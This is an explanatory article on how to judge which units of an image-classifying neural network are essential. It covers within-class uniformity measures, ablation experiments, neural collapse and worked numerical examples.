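# How to tell which units of a neural network are essential to classification

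## What a unit is, and two ways its activity can be near-identical across a class

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the constants in this arithmetic over many labelled examples until the labels are mostly correct. To learn how a trained network arrives at its labels, researchers record the intermediate numbers it computes. Some of these numbers barely change from one picture of a cat to the next. The network may need such a number to recognise cats, or the number may be a duplicate of another, a constant unrelated to cats, a value that no later step uses, or one part of a code spread over many numbers. The recordings can look much the same in all these cases.

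### Layers, units and scores

A network computes in stages, called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list of numbers for the next layer. Each number in that list is the output of one unit, or neuron. In a fully connected layer, a unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged, so a ReLU unit is off for some pictures and on for others. A unit's output for a given picture is called its activation. Activations change with the picture even though the weights and biases stay fixed once training ends.

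Convolutional layers, the main layers in many image classifiers, apply a small grid of weights (a filter) at every position of the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map or channel. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on a design close to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The first layer has 96 feature maps of 55 × 55 positions, and the fifth has 256 maps of 13 × 13. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each follow, and then 1,000 outputs, one for each class. Li and colleagues count a whole feature map as one unit and use "filter", "channel", "neuron" and "unit" interchangeably. But in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" for a single weight, which is one of the many connections that make up a unit.

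Researchers usually average a feature map over positions to get one activation per picture. The average discards location, so two cat pictures with equal activations may still have quite different maps. For example, one map may have a strong response in one corner and the other a weak response everywhere.

The last layer turns activations into scores, one per class. If z is the list of activations in the layer before it, the score of class i is

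score_i = w_i · z + b_i

where w_i holds the weights into that score and b_i is its bias. The class with the highest score becomes the label. With only two classes a single score is enough: positive means "cat", negative means "dog". Accuracy is the share of pictures, normally ones held back from training, that get the right label, and class accuracy is the same share among the pictures of one class.

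Accuracy depends only on which score is highest, so the activations can change a lot without affecting it. *Artificial Structure Function Search* (Illeperuma, Pina et al., 2026) gives a sufficient condition for this. Let the margin γ be the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the others, and let B be the length of the longest weight vector w_i. If z moves by a distance ε, each score changes by at most Bε, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Bε. The label therefore stays correct whenever ε is smaller than γ/(2B). A unit can raise the correct score on every cat picture and still make no difference to accuracy if the margins are wide enough without it.

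### One steady unit, or several units in step

"Near-identical across a class" can describe a single unit or a group of them. A single unit shows within-class uniformity when it gives nearly the same activation for every example of a class, such as 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 on three cat pictures. Two or more units match when their activations are nearly the same as each other, or rise and fall together, across those examples. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, if one unit has activations of 0.3, 4.0 and 1.2 on the three pictures and another has 0.6, 8.0 and 2.4, the units match because the second's activations are always double the first's, but neither unit is uniform.

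Uniformity needs a yardstick, because a spread of 0.1 is small if the unit averages 2 on cats and 0 on dogs, and large if it averages 2.00 and 2.05. The usual yardstick is the distance between classes. For one unit, let μ_k and σ_k be the mean and standard deviation of its activation on class k, n_k the number of examples in that class, and μ the mean over all examples. Then

R = Σ n_k σ_k² / Σ n_k (μ_k − μ)²

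with both sums running over the classes. The numerator is the variation within classes and the denominator the variation between them. R is zero for a unit whose class means differ and which gives a single value in each class. Turned upside down, it is the Fisher score, a long-established criterion for picking useful input features that Gu, Li and Han (2012), in *Generalized Fisher Score for Feature Selection*, set out and then try to improve.

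R pools all classes, so a unit that is steady on cats but erratic on everything else can still get a poor value. For a claim about cats alone, the right comparison is between the cat variance σ² and the variation between classes. R is also undefined for a unit that outputs the same number for every picture, because both sums are zero. Such a unit is perfectly uniform within each class but carries no information about the class.

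*Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) uses a version of R for a whole layer. It divides the trace of the within-class covariance matrix by the trace of the between-class one, which is the sum of all units' numerators divided by the sum of their denominators. This ratio can be small even if some units have a large R, as long as those units vary little compared with the rest. The ratio depends heavily on the task, and on hard tasks activity may be only modestly similar across a class. Citing measurements from 2020, *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) puts the ratio at about 0.0001 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

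For matching units the standard measure is the correlation between units i and j,

r_ij = E[(x_i − μ_i)(x_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

where x_i is the activation of unit i, μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation over the examples in use, and E is the average over those examples. It runs from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues chose it because it ignores scale: a unit that always gives double the activation of another correlates with it at exactly 1. On convolutional layers they did not average the maps first but took each position as a separate observation, so that two maps had to respond in the same places to get a high value. Illeperuma and colleagues use cosine similarity, which leaves out the subtraction of the means. The two measures can disagree sharply about units with a large constant part, since a shared constant raises the cosine and has no effect on the correlation.

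The choice of examples matters as much as the formula. Li and colleagues computed correlations over a full validation set, with all classes mixed. If there are only two classes, any two units that are perfectly uniform within each class, and whose averages differ between the classes, must correlate at 1 or −1, because each unit takes only two values and a straight line always runs through two points. Their correlation gives no information beyond their uniformity. With ten or a thousand classes this is not guaranteed, so a high correlation is evidence that two units respond to the classes in the same way. Over the cat pictures alone, a perfectly uniform unit has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation with any other unit is undefined. For an almost uniform unit, the correlation compares only the small fluctuations that remain.

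Any such finding also holds only for the images it was based on. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) sorts ReLU units by which inputs activate them and defines two units as identical only "on the sample", so they may respond differently to another image.

### What "essential" means

A unit is essential if removing it, with the rest of the network left as it is, clearly lowers accuracy on a class. Removal here means ablation, the replacement of the unit's activation by a value that no longer depends on the picture. As a formula, for a class c, a set of units S and a replacement value a,

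drop = (accuracy on c, network intact) − (accuracy on c, units in S held at a)

and S is essential for c if the drop is clearly larger than what the removal of as many randomly chosen units would cause. The question "is this unit essential?" has no answer until somebody fixes c, S and a, and also rules out any retraining between the two measurements.

Whether a unit seems essential can depend on which class is tested. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a version of AlexNet that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place and set to zero one feature map that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With equally many test pictures per class, a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06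 points. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reported a similar pattern in a network for sound. Switching off 26 units specific to classical music and jazz changed the accuracy on individual genres more than switching off random units did, and accuracy on country and pop went up.

Testing units one at a time can also mislead, because a set of units can be essential when no single member is. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) examined a small digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer. For one pair of units, the network classified more than half of the sixes correctly when either unit was removed alone but misclassified them when both were removed. Gu and colleagues had described the same problem for input features in general. Two features can score badly alone but very well together, and two that score well alone can be so highly correlated that one is superfluous.

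How important a unit appears depends partly on the value that replaces its activity. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two kinds of damage. Holding a unit at a fixed value removes the information it carried about the image, which is the loss we want to measure. But the fixed value may also mislead later layers, by resembling the value for a different input or by being inconsistent with the other activations. Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage and compared it with zero and with the component's average in GPT-2 small, a language model, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the average, so most of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from the use of zero. The components were larger blocks, not single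 units, and the proportions may be different in an image classifier. There is still no settled choice of replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary but uses it for the main experiments, then repeats them with averages.

Retraining a network after removing units shows what it could learn to do without, rather than what it depends on, and it can usually learn to do without a great deal. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) found that networks recover from losing filters, even ones picked at random, once the remaining filters are trained further. In the 2019 ablation study, VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, lost a quarter of the filters in one of its two most sensitive layers. After one more pass through the training data, its top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the five highest scores) was within one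 percentage point of the original. *Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) likewise reports that a few passes bring pruned networks close to, or above, the original's accuracy.

When Chen and colleagues deleted the largest tenth of all individual weights, 20 passes did not repair the damage, though networks recovered from the loss of any other tenth. Chen and colleagues concede that a deletion on this scale may leave the network too little capacity. The experiment also removed single weights, not units. None of these recoveries shows what a trained network uses, because a network can depend on a filter now and learn to do without it after more training.

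### An invented network with five units

The following invented network is small enough to check by hand. It has five ReLU units in its last hidden layer and a single "cat" score with a bias of −5.5. It labels a picture "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The five activations don't vary from one cat picture to another, or from one dog picture to another.

| Unit | Activation, cat | Activation, dog | Weight into "cat" score | Contribution, cat | Contribution, dog |
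|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a cat, the contributions add up to 8, and the bias lowers the score to 2.5. For a dog, they add up to 4, and the score is −1.5. The network labels every picture correctly.

All five units are perfectly uniform within each class. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, units 1, 2 and 5 have a between-class variance of 1 and an R of zero, the best possible value, and their correlations with one another are exactly 1. For units 3 and 4, R is zero divided by zero, and the correlation with any other unit is undefined. The cosine similarity between units 1 and 4 is defined and fairly high, at 0.71, although unit 4 gives the same output for cats and dogs.

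Units 1 and 2 supply the whole difference of 4 points between the cat score and the dog score, 2 points each. Unit 5 has the same activations as units 1 and 2, but its weight is 0, so it adds nothing to the score. Unit 3 has a weight of 1, but it also adds nothing because its activation is 0. Unit 4 makes the largest contribution, 4 points, but it adds them for both cats and dogs, which has the same effect as raising the bias from −5.5 to −1.5.

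## Why trained classifiers respond almost uniformly within a class

The five units in the invented network were perfectly uniform by assumption, but ordinary training brings many real classifiers close to the same state. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three families of convolutional image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, including MNIST and ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks labelled almost every training image correctly, for up to 350 passes through the data. During this terminal phase of training, the activations in the last hidden layer kept moving towards the average for their class, a process they called neural collapse.

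### Four properties and a measure

Let z again be the list of activations in the last hidden layer. Let μ_k be the average of z over class k, now a list with one number per unit, μ the average over all pictures, and C the number of classes. With equally many pictures per class, two matrices summarise how the activations vary:

Σ_W = average over all pictures of (z − μ_k)(z − μ_k)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

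The matrices Σ_W and Σ_B both have one row and one column per unit. The diagonal of Σ_W contains each unit's variance within classes, and the diagonal of Σ_B contains the variance of each unit's class means. The other entries are the covariances between pairs of units. Neural collapse consists of four trends over the course of training.

| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| NC1, variability collapse | The activations of a class converge on the class mean | Σ_W → 0 |
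| NC2, equal spacing | Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart | ‖μ_k − μ‖ becomes equal for all k; the cosine between any two centred means → −1/(C − 1) |
| NC3, self-duality | The weights into a class's score point the same way as its centred mean | w_k → α(μ_k − μ), with one constant α for all classes |
| NC4, nearest class centre | The label becomes that of the closest class mean | argmax_k (w_k · z + b_k) → argmin_k ‖z − μ_k‖ |

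The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. Papyan and colleagues also proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, an optimal last layer must have the other two properties.

They measured NC1 by

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B only along directions in which the class means differ. Like R, it sets the variation within classes against the variation between them.

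For a worked case, take three units and three classes with these mean activations:

| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Every unit averages 2 overall, so the centred means are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). They have equal lengths, and the cosine between any two is −1/2, as NC2 requires. Σ_B has 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and its pseudo-inverse is Σ_B/9. If each activation lies 0.3 above or below its class mean, equally often and independently of the other units, Σ_W has 0.09 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the measure is 3 × 0.09 × (2/9) / 3 = 0.02. If the deviations shrink to 0.03, the measure falls to 0.0002.

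This measure can be zero even when single units vary within a class. Suppose the three units always deviate together, all up by 0.3 or all down by 0.3. Every entry of Σ_W is then 0.09, and the measure is zero because the class means don't differ along that direction. Yet each unit varies as much within its class as before. The ratio of traces from the previous section, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), is 0.045 in both cases. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, preferred this ratio because it is easier to analyse. It is also safer for claims about single units, since it is zero only if every unit's within-class variance is zero.

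### Why further training draws a class together

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy. For a picture of class k it is

loss = −log( exp(score_k) / Σ_i exp(score_i) )

The loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. With two classes, a correctly classified picture has a loss of 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. The weights therefore continue to change after the network classifies every training picture correctly.

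Wide margins alone don't require equal activations, but training usually also includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. Theorists study the combined effect in the "unconstrained features model", which treats the last-layer activations as free variables and penalises their squares too. If a unit has activations of 1 and 3 on two cat pictures, its penalty is 1 + 9 = 10. Changing both activations to 2 would lower the penalty to 4 + 4 = 8 without raising the average loss on the two pictures, because for fixed weights the loss is a convex function of the activations. Any spread within a class therefore increases the penalty without reducing the average loss.

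Tirer and colleagues restate a theorem about a version of this model with squared error as the loss and no biases. Every optimum of that version has identical activations within each class, unless the penalties are so strong that everything shrinks to zero. A real network is more constrained, because the same weights process every picture and the output of earlier layers limits what a late layer can produce. Tirer and colleagues add a term that ties the last layer's activations to those of an earlier layer, and prove that the variation within classes still shrinks from that layer to the last. They note that in practice the measures of collapse level off above zero.

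*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) analyses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained from very small weights, without treating the activations as free variables or using weight decay. Early in training, each unit either turns its incoming weights towards the average image of one class or stops responding to any training image. Later, training's tendency to widen margins aligns all units of a class with a single direction in the input. The proof relies on strong assumptions, chiefly that images of the same class correlate positively and images of different classes negatively.

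That network's end state also differs slightly from full collapse. The activations of a class lie on one line through zero, but some pictures may be further along it than others. In the terms used here, the units that respond to a class match perfectly, since their activations are fixed multiples of each other, but their responses need not be uniform across the class's pictures.

### Networks that collapse and networks that don't

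Papyan and colleagues used one training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and weight decay. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used more than 3,900 training runs to test how much the collapse depends on the training method. They trained small ResNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with six optimisers and various strengths of momentum and weight decay. Without weight decay, they saw no real collapse in runs of practical length, though they could not rule out that it would happen eventually.

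Collapse also depended on how the optimiser applied weight decay. Adam adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling the step, whereas its variant AdamW shrinks the weights separately. Zhao and colleagues found collapse with Adam and reported that AdamW does not produce it. Their reason was that under AdamW the sum of all the classes' weight vectors moved away from zero, whereas NC2 and NC3 together require it to be zero.

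But only NC1 matters for uniformity, and the optimizers differ much less on it. On FashionMNIST, NC1 ended at 0.05 with SGD, 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW, in each case at least 97% below its value before training. It reached 0.01 in the AdamW run whose weights aligned best with the class means, though even there the alignment was poor. So a network trained with AdamW can have almost uniform units without the rest of the geometry, which Zhao and colleagues call partial neural collapse. When they moved step by step from AdamW to Adam on MNIST, the geometry improved smoothly but validation accuracy hardly changed, so good accuracy does not require the full geometry.

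*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that collapse sets in when the average length of the activation vector reaches a threshold, which is stable for a given combination of model and dataset. Depth, width and weight decay change how soon training reaches this threshold. Training can stop well short of collapse. *The Sign Code* (2026) examines fully connected networks of many widths and depths after 80 passes through SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. In most of them, NC1 was still above 1. Yet in the networks that were wide and deep enough, the pattern of positive and negative activations already separated the classes well.

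Collapse is not universal in theory either. *CÆNL* (2026) summarises results in which full collapse in every layer is not optimal for some deep models, and others in which approximate collapse is optimal for certain ResNets and transformers and becomes more exact with depth. It also cites an analysis in which shallow networks collapse but classify new data poorly when the signal in the images is weak.

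### Earlier layers and new pictures

The original measurements covered only the last hidden layer. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) examines the earlier layers of a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18, on five datasets. In most cases, the variation within classes fell steadily through the first part of the network and then levelled off. The angles between class means kept widening to the end of the network. Activations within a class can therefore become nearly uniform well before the last layer, and before the classes are fully separated.

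The exception was CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, where Parker and colleagues found no significant decrease in within-class variation over training. They treated every position of a feature map as a separate number, which is a stricter test than checking whether the map's average is uniform within a class.

In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) tracked the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in each layer during training. It tended to rise in early layers and fall in later ones. This is consistent with the earlier result from Parker and colleagues, who compared layers of a finished network, because the ratio can rise in an early layer during training and still be lower in the next layer. Sciandra and colleagues then removed the late layers partway through training, attached a small replacement and continued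 training, reaching accuracy close to that of the full network. The layers where activations contract most could therefore be replaced, but only with further training.

Papyan and colleagues and Parker and colleagues report variances only for training pictures. The evidence for new pictures is divided. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites a 2022 study that found collapse only on the training set and a 2021 study that found it on test pictures and even on new classes.

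A network that misclassifies some test pictures cannot show complete collapse on them. If the network picks the nearest class mean, a misclassified picture must lie closer to another class's mean than to its own. The VGG network of Papyan and colleagues got 88.65% of CIFAR-10 test pictures right, so it misclassified about one in nine, and their ImageNet networks misclassified more than a third. In the worked case, if a tenth of new cat pictures produced responses typical of dogs, the standard deviation of unit 1 on cats would rise from 0.3 to about 0.95. Responses within a class may therefore be less uniform on new pictures than on training pictures.

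### What collapse implies for a single unit

Under NC1 the whole diagonal of Σ_W goes to zero, so every unit in the layer becomes uniform within every class, and uniformity cannot identify the units the network needs. In the worked case, if each class has the weights that NC3 prescribes, with α = 1 and no bias, the cat score is 2z₁ − z₂ − z₃ and the other two scores follow the same pattern. All three units have the same R of 0.045, but holding unit 1 at zero makes the network misclassify every cat, while holding unit 3 at zero causes no errors on cats. Holding unit 1 at its overall average of 2 instead of zero causes no errors in any class.

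In a layer that has not collapsed, a uniform unit is at least unusual. Any report of a uniform unit should therefore include the ratio for the whole layer, which shows whether the layer has collapsed. Under NC3, a unit's weight into a score is proportional to how far its class mean lies from its overall mean. A fully collapsed last layer therefore cannot contain a unit like unit 5 of the invented network, which differed between cats and dogs but had a weight of zero. Partial collapse of the kind seen with AdamW does not rule out such a unit.

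The four properties do not settle which units respond to which class. Papyan and colleagues define the arrangement of class means only up to size and "other poses", and Tirer and colleagues note that any rotation of an optimum in their simplified model is equally good. The worked case can illustrate this as well. Turn the triangle of class means by a quarter turn in its own plane, and the activations become:

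| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.00 | 3.73 | 0.27 |
| Dog | 0.27 | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| Bird | 3.73 | 0.27 | 2.00 |

The rotation doesn't change the lengths of the means or the angles and distances between them, and if the weights are rotated in the same way, all the scores stay the same too. Both arrangements are therefore equally collapsed, although their individual units respond differently. In the first, each unit is high for one class and low for the other two. In the second, each unit has a different level for every class, and unit 1's response to cats is exactly its overall average.

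ReLU units can remove some of this freedom, because their activations are never negative. Min and colleagues proved that the class means in their network are perpendicular to one another. Two lists of non-negative numbers are perpendicular only if every product of corresponding entries is zero, so each unit can be active for at most one class, though many units may respond to the same class.

Whether the means become perpendicular depends on the training set-up. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) showed in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* that, for free activations and squared error, the uncentred means go from a simplex to a perpendicular arrangement as the penalty on the last layer's biases increases. In both tables above, all activations are positive but no two means are perpendicular, so the ReLU alone is not enough to make them perpendicular. Finding out how a given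 network has divided the classes among its units still requires measurement.

### Structure that survives collapse

Almost uniform activations can still differ systematically. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on only the merged labels. As expected, its activations collapsed into five clusters with the usual geometry. But within each cluster, the two original classes formed separate groups, which persisted even after 1,000 passes through the data.

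To find out how much of the original labelling was left, Yang and colleagues compressed the activations to two dimensions and used a clustering algorithm to split each merged class in two without the original labels. They then trained a probe, a small linear classifier, to predict these reconstructed labels from the activations. The probe reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The researchers helped the procedure by giving the algorithm the number of groups to look for and by matching the groups to the real classes in whichever way gave the highest score.

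The groups partly reflect how similar the pictures are. When Yang and colleagues used the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100 as labels, bicycles and motorcycles blended together but stayed apart from buses and trains. When they merged the classes at random instead, the groups separated much better. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

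A unit that responds almost uniformly within a class may still carry information about differences within it. For example, if aeroplanes and dogs are merged into one class, a unit might average 4.00 on aeroplanes, 4.02 on dogs and 1 on everything else. Such small differences are little evidence of what the network needs for classification, since its training labels never required it to tell aeroplanes from dogs.

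*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) tracks, layer by layer, the correlations among units within each class, which depend on the same small remainders. As collapse proceeded, the pattern of correlations varied more within each class, while the average patterns of different classes moved further apart. Two units that seem to match on one sample of cat pictures late in training may therefore match less well on the next.

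## The view that such units are class detectors the network depends on

A unit may respond to nearly every picture of a class because it detects the class or an object typical of it, and later layers may use that detection to choose the label. For example, a unit might respond consistently to bedrooms because it detects beds. If it were removed, the network would fail to recognize many bedrooms, but overall accuracy would barely change because bedrooms are only one class among hundreds.

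This view grew out of work on visualising units. Researchers collected the images that activated each unit most and found that, for many units in late layers, these images shared a recognisable subject, such as dog heads or bicycle wheels. That alone does not show that the network uses these units. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues reported that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicts how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this result that year, but found that the losses in accuracy are concentrated in a few classes.

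### Removing single units from a scene classifier

Zhou and colleagues switched off one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, then measured accuracy on 200 validation pictures of each kind of place. Removing the bed unit described earlier lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points, or 46 of the 200 pictures. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

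The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes can exaggerate a unit's importance, because any disturbance moves some pictures across a boundary between classes, and the maximum selects the class that happened to lose most. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's list of activations at random, set one coordinate of the rotated list to zero, and rotated the list back. This removes a random mixture of all the units instead of one unit. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed single units, both in AlexNet and in the more recent ResNet18. Neural collapse alone gives no reason to expect single units to carry more class-specific information than such mixtures, but in these two trained networks they did.

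Zhou and colleagues also removed units cumulatively. For each class, they removed the unit whose loss hurt that class most, then searched again among the rest. On average, class accuracy fell by about 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random sequences of units made a negligible difference. But such a search also picks up units whose removal hurts the class only by chance on the pictures used. They describe no separate set of pictures for the search, so this selection may account for part of the loss.

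Next they looked for properties that predict which units matter. One was class selectivity, which for class k is

selectivity = (m_k − m_rest) / (m_k + m_rest)

where m_k is the unit's mean activation on class k and m_rest its mean activation on all other classes. A unit's overall selectivity is its highest value for any class. It is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it is active for only one. More selective units tended to cause a smaller loss of overall accuracy but a larger loss in their worst-hit class. The correlation between a unit's activation and the network's predicted probability for a class gave the same pattern, and so, less strongly, did the match between the unit and a visual concept such as "bed". The total size of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of loss.

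These properties also helped to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet five times from different random starting weights. They fitted a simple classifier to the units of three of these networks and used it to predict the most affected of the 365 classes for each unit in the other two. It was right for 38% to 39% of the units, depending on the property, whereas a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time.

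However, none of the properties measures within-class uniformity. Selectivity uses only averages, so a unit with activations of 2, 2 and 2 on three cat pictures has the same selectivity as one with 0, 0 and 6 if they respond alike to other classes. The experiments therefore support the claim that networks depend on detectors, but only indirectly support the claim that a steady response marks a unit as one. High selectivity also doesn't guarantee that the network depends on a unit. Unit 5 of the invented network has the highest possible selectivity, 1, but no influence on the score.

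Training also affects how much a class depends on single units. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which keeps the network from relying on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half the channels of the last convolutional layer, the largest class losses became much smaller for all units in that layer. These losses grew in the layer before it, and overall accuracy was 2% lower. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and is common in later networks, also reduced the class-specific information in single units. Findings about single units in plain AlexNet therefore may not carry over to networks trained with either method.

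### Small sets of units that carry one class

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues took the same approach to VGG-16, a larger network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They first labelled the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 1% and compared them with the regions that a separate program had outlined as, say, "tree" or "snow". The units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

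The matches were loose. One unit responded to aeroplanes, but the regions where it was active overlapped the outlined aeroplanes by only 9%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. Even so, on pictures from a different collection, a simple threshold on the unit's peak activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, with both groups weighted equally. The network's labels were places, such as airfields and hangars, and did not include "aeroplane".

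Bau and colleagues then set units to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one class from all the rest. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because with equally many pictures in each of 365 classes, a network that never answered "ski resort" would still be right on 364 pictures out of 365. A balanced measure gives the ski resorts and all the other pictures equal total weight, so this network would score 50%, the level of chance.

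| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Balanced accuracy, ski resort | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The balanced accuracy figures understate how much worse the network gets at recognising ski resorts. If it almost never mistakes another place for a ski resort, its original balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resort pictures, falling to about 28% after losing four units and about 7% after losing twenty. The four units responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses.

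Bau and colleagues ranked the units by their individual effects on training pictures, then measured the effect of removing whole sets on validation pictures. This makes selection by luck less of a problem than in the greedy search, because a unit that ranked high by chance would have no reason to matter on the new pictures. However, the ranking tests units one at a time, so it can miss two units that matter only when both are removed.

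The ski resort result was typical. On average across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. The 20 units are thus enough to separate their class from the rest fairly well, but not to sort pictures into all the classes. With only the ski resort units left, the network labelled 2.1% of all pictures correctly.

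"Class detector" is a loose name for most of these units, because the evidence fits detectors of objects that classes share better than it fits one detector per class. The units that best matched a visual concept were important for many classes, while those important for one class or none were harder to interpret. A unit that detects snow, for example, helps the network recognize ski resorts and presumably other snowy places. It will respond uniformly to pictures of ski resorts only if they contain similar amounts of snow.

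Bau and colleagues found further support using 1,000 adversarial images, pictures altered too slightly to see but enough to make a network give the wrong label. The units whose activations changed most were those identified in the removal experiments as important for the original class and the wrong one. When an attack made the network label a ski resort as a bedroom, responses to snow and mountains fell, and responses to beds and sofas rose. This experiment removed no units, so its agreement with the removal experiments does not depend on what replaces a missing activation.

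*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (2022) describes a weaker test, in which researchers switched off random units in every layer of a face-recognition network. Recognition was only slightly worse with 10% of the units off and failed completely with 70% to 90% off. At every level of damage, only the units selective for particular people contributed to telling identities apart. But random damage affects selective and non-selective units alike, so the test shows which units carried the information about identity, but not how the network would perform if only the selective units were switched off.

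### Paths through the whole network

The removals so far were confined to one layer and used the same units for every picture of a class. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for the channels that matter in all layers at once, and did so separately for each picture. They multiplied every channel by its own adjustable number, a gate. A gate of 0 switches the channel off, 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it. With the network's weights fixed, they adjusted the gates to reduce

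−Σ p_i log q_i + γ Σ λ_j

where p_i is the original network's probability for class i, q_i the probability with the gates in place, λ_j the gate of channel j, and γ a constant, here 0.05. The first term is smallest when the gated network gives the same probabilities as the original, and the second rewards small gates. All gates started at 1. After 30 rounds of adjustment, Wang and colleagues kept the best setting that left the predicted label unchanged. The true label played no part, so the method also finds a path for a wrong answer.

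On VGG-16 and ImageNet, an average of 13.5% of the channels remained. Wang and colleagues checked these paths by switching off the path channels with the largest gates in the original, ungated network. Switching off the top 1% of them, about five of the network's some 4,000 channels (0.13%), lowered accuracy by 33.84%. Switching off the entire path brought accuracy close to zero. The top five or so channels could be different for every picture, so this does not identify a fixed set of units that a class needs.

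Pictures of the same class tended to have similar gates. When Wang and colleagues grouped pictures by their gates alone, the groups matched the real classes better in deeper layers. But gates also varied within a class. Pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, fell into three groups. One showed the fish from the side, another showed anglers holding it, and the third contained mostly pictures that were hard to classify. The set of channels a picture needs therefore varies with its layout as well as its class.

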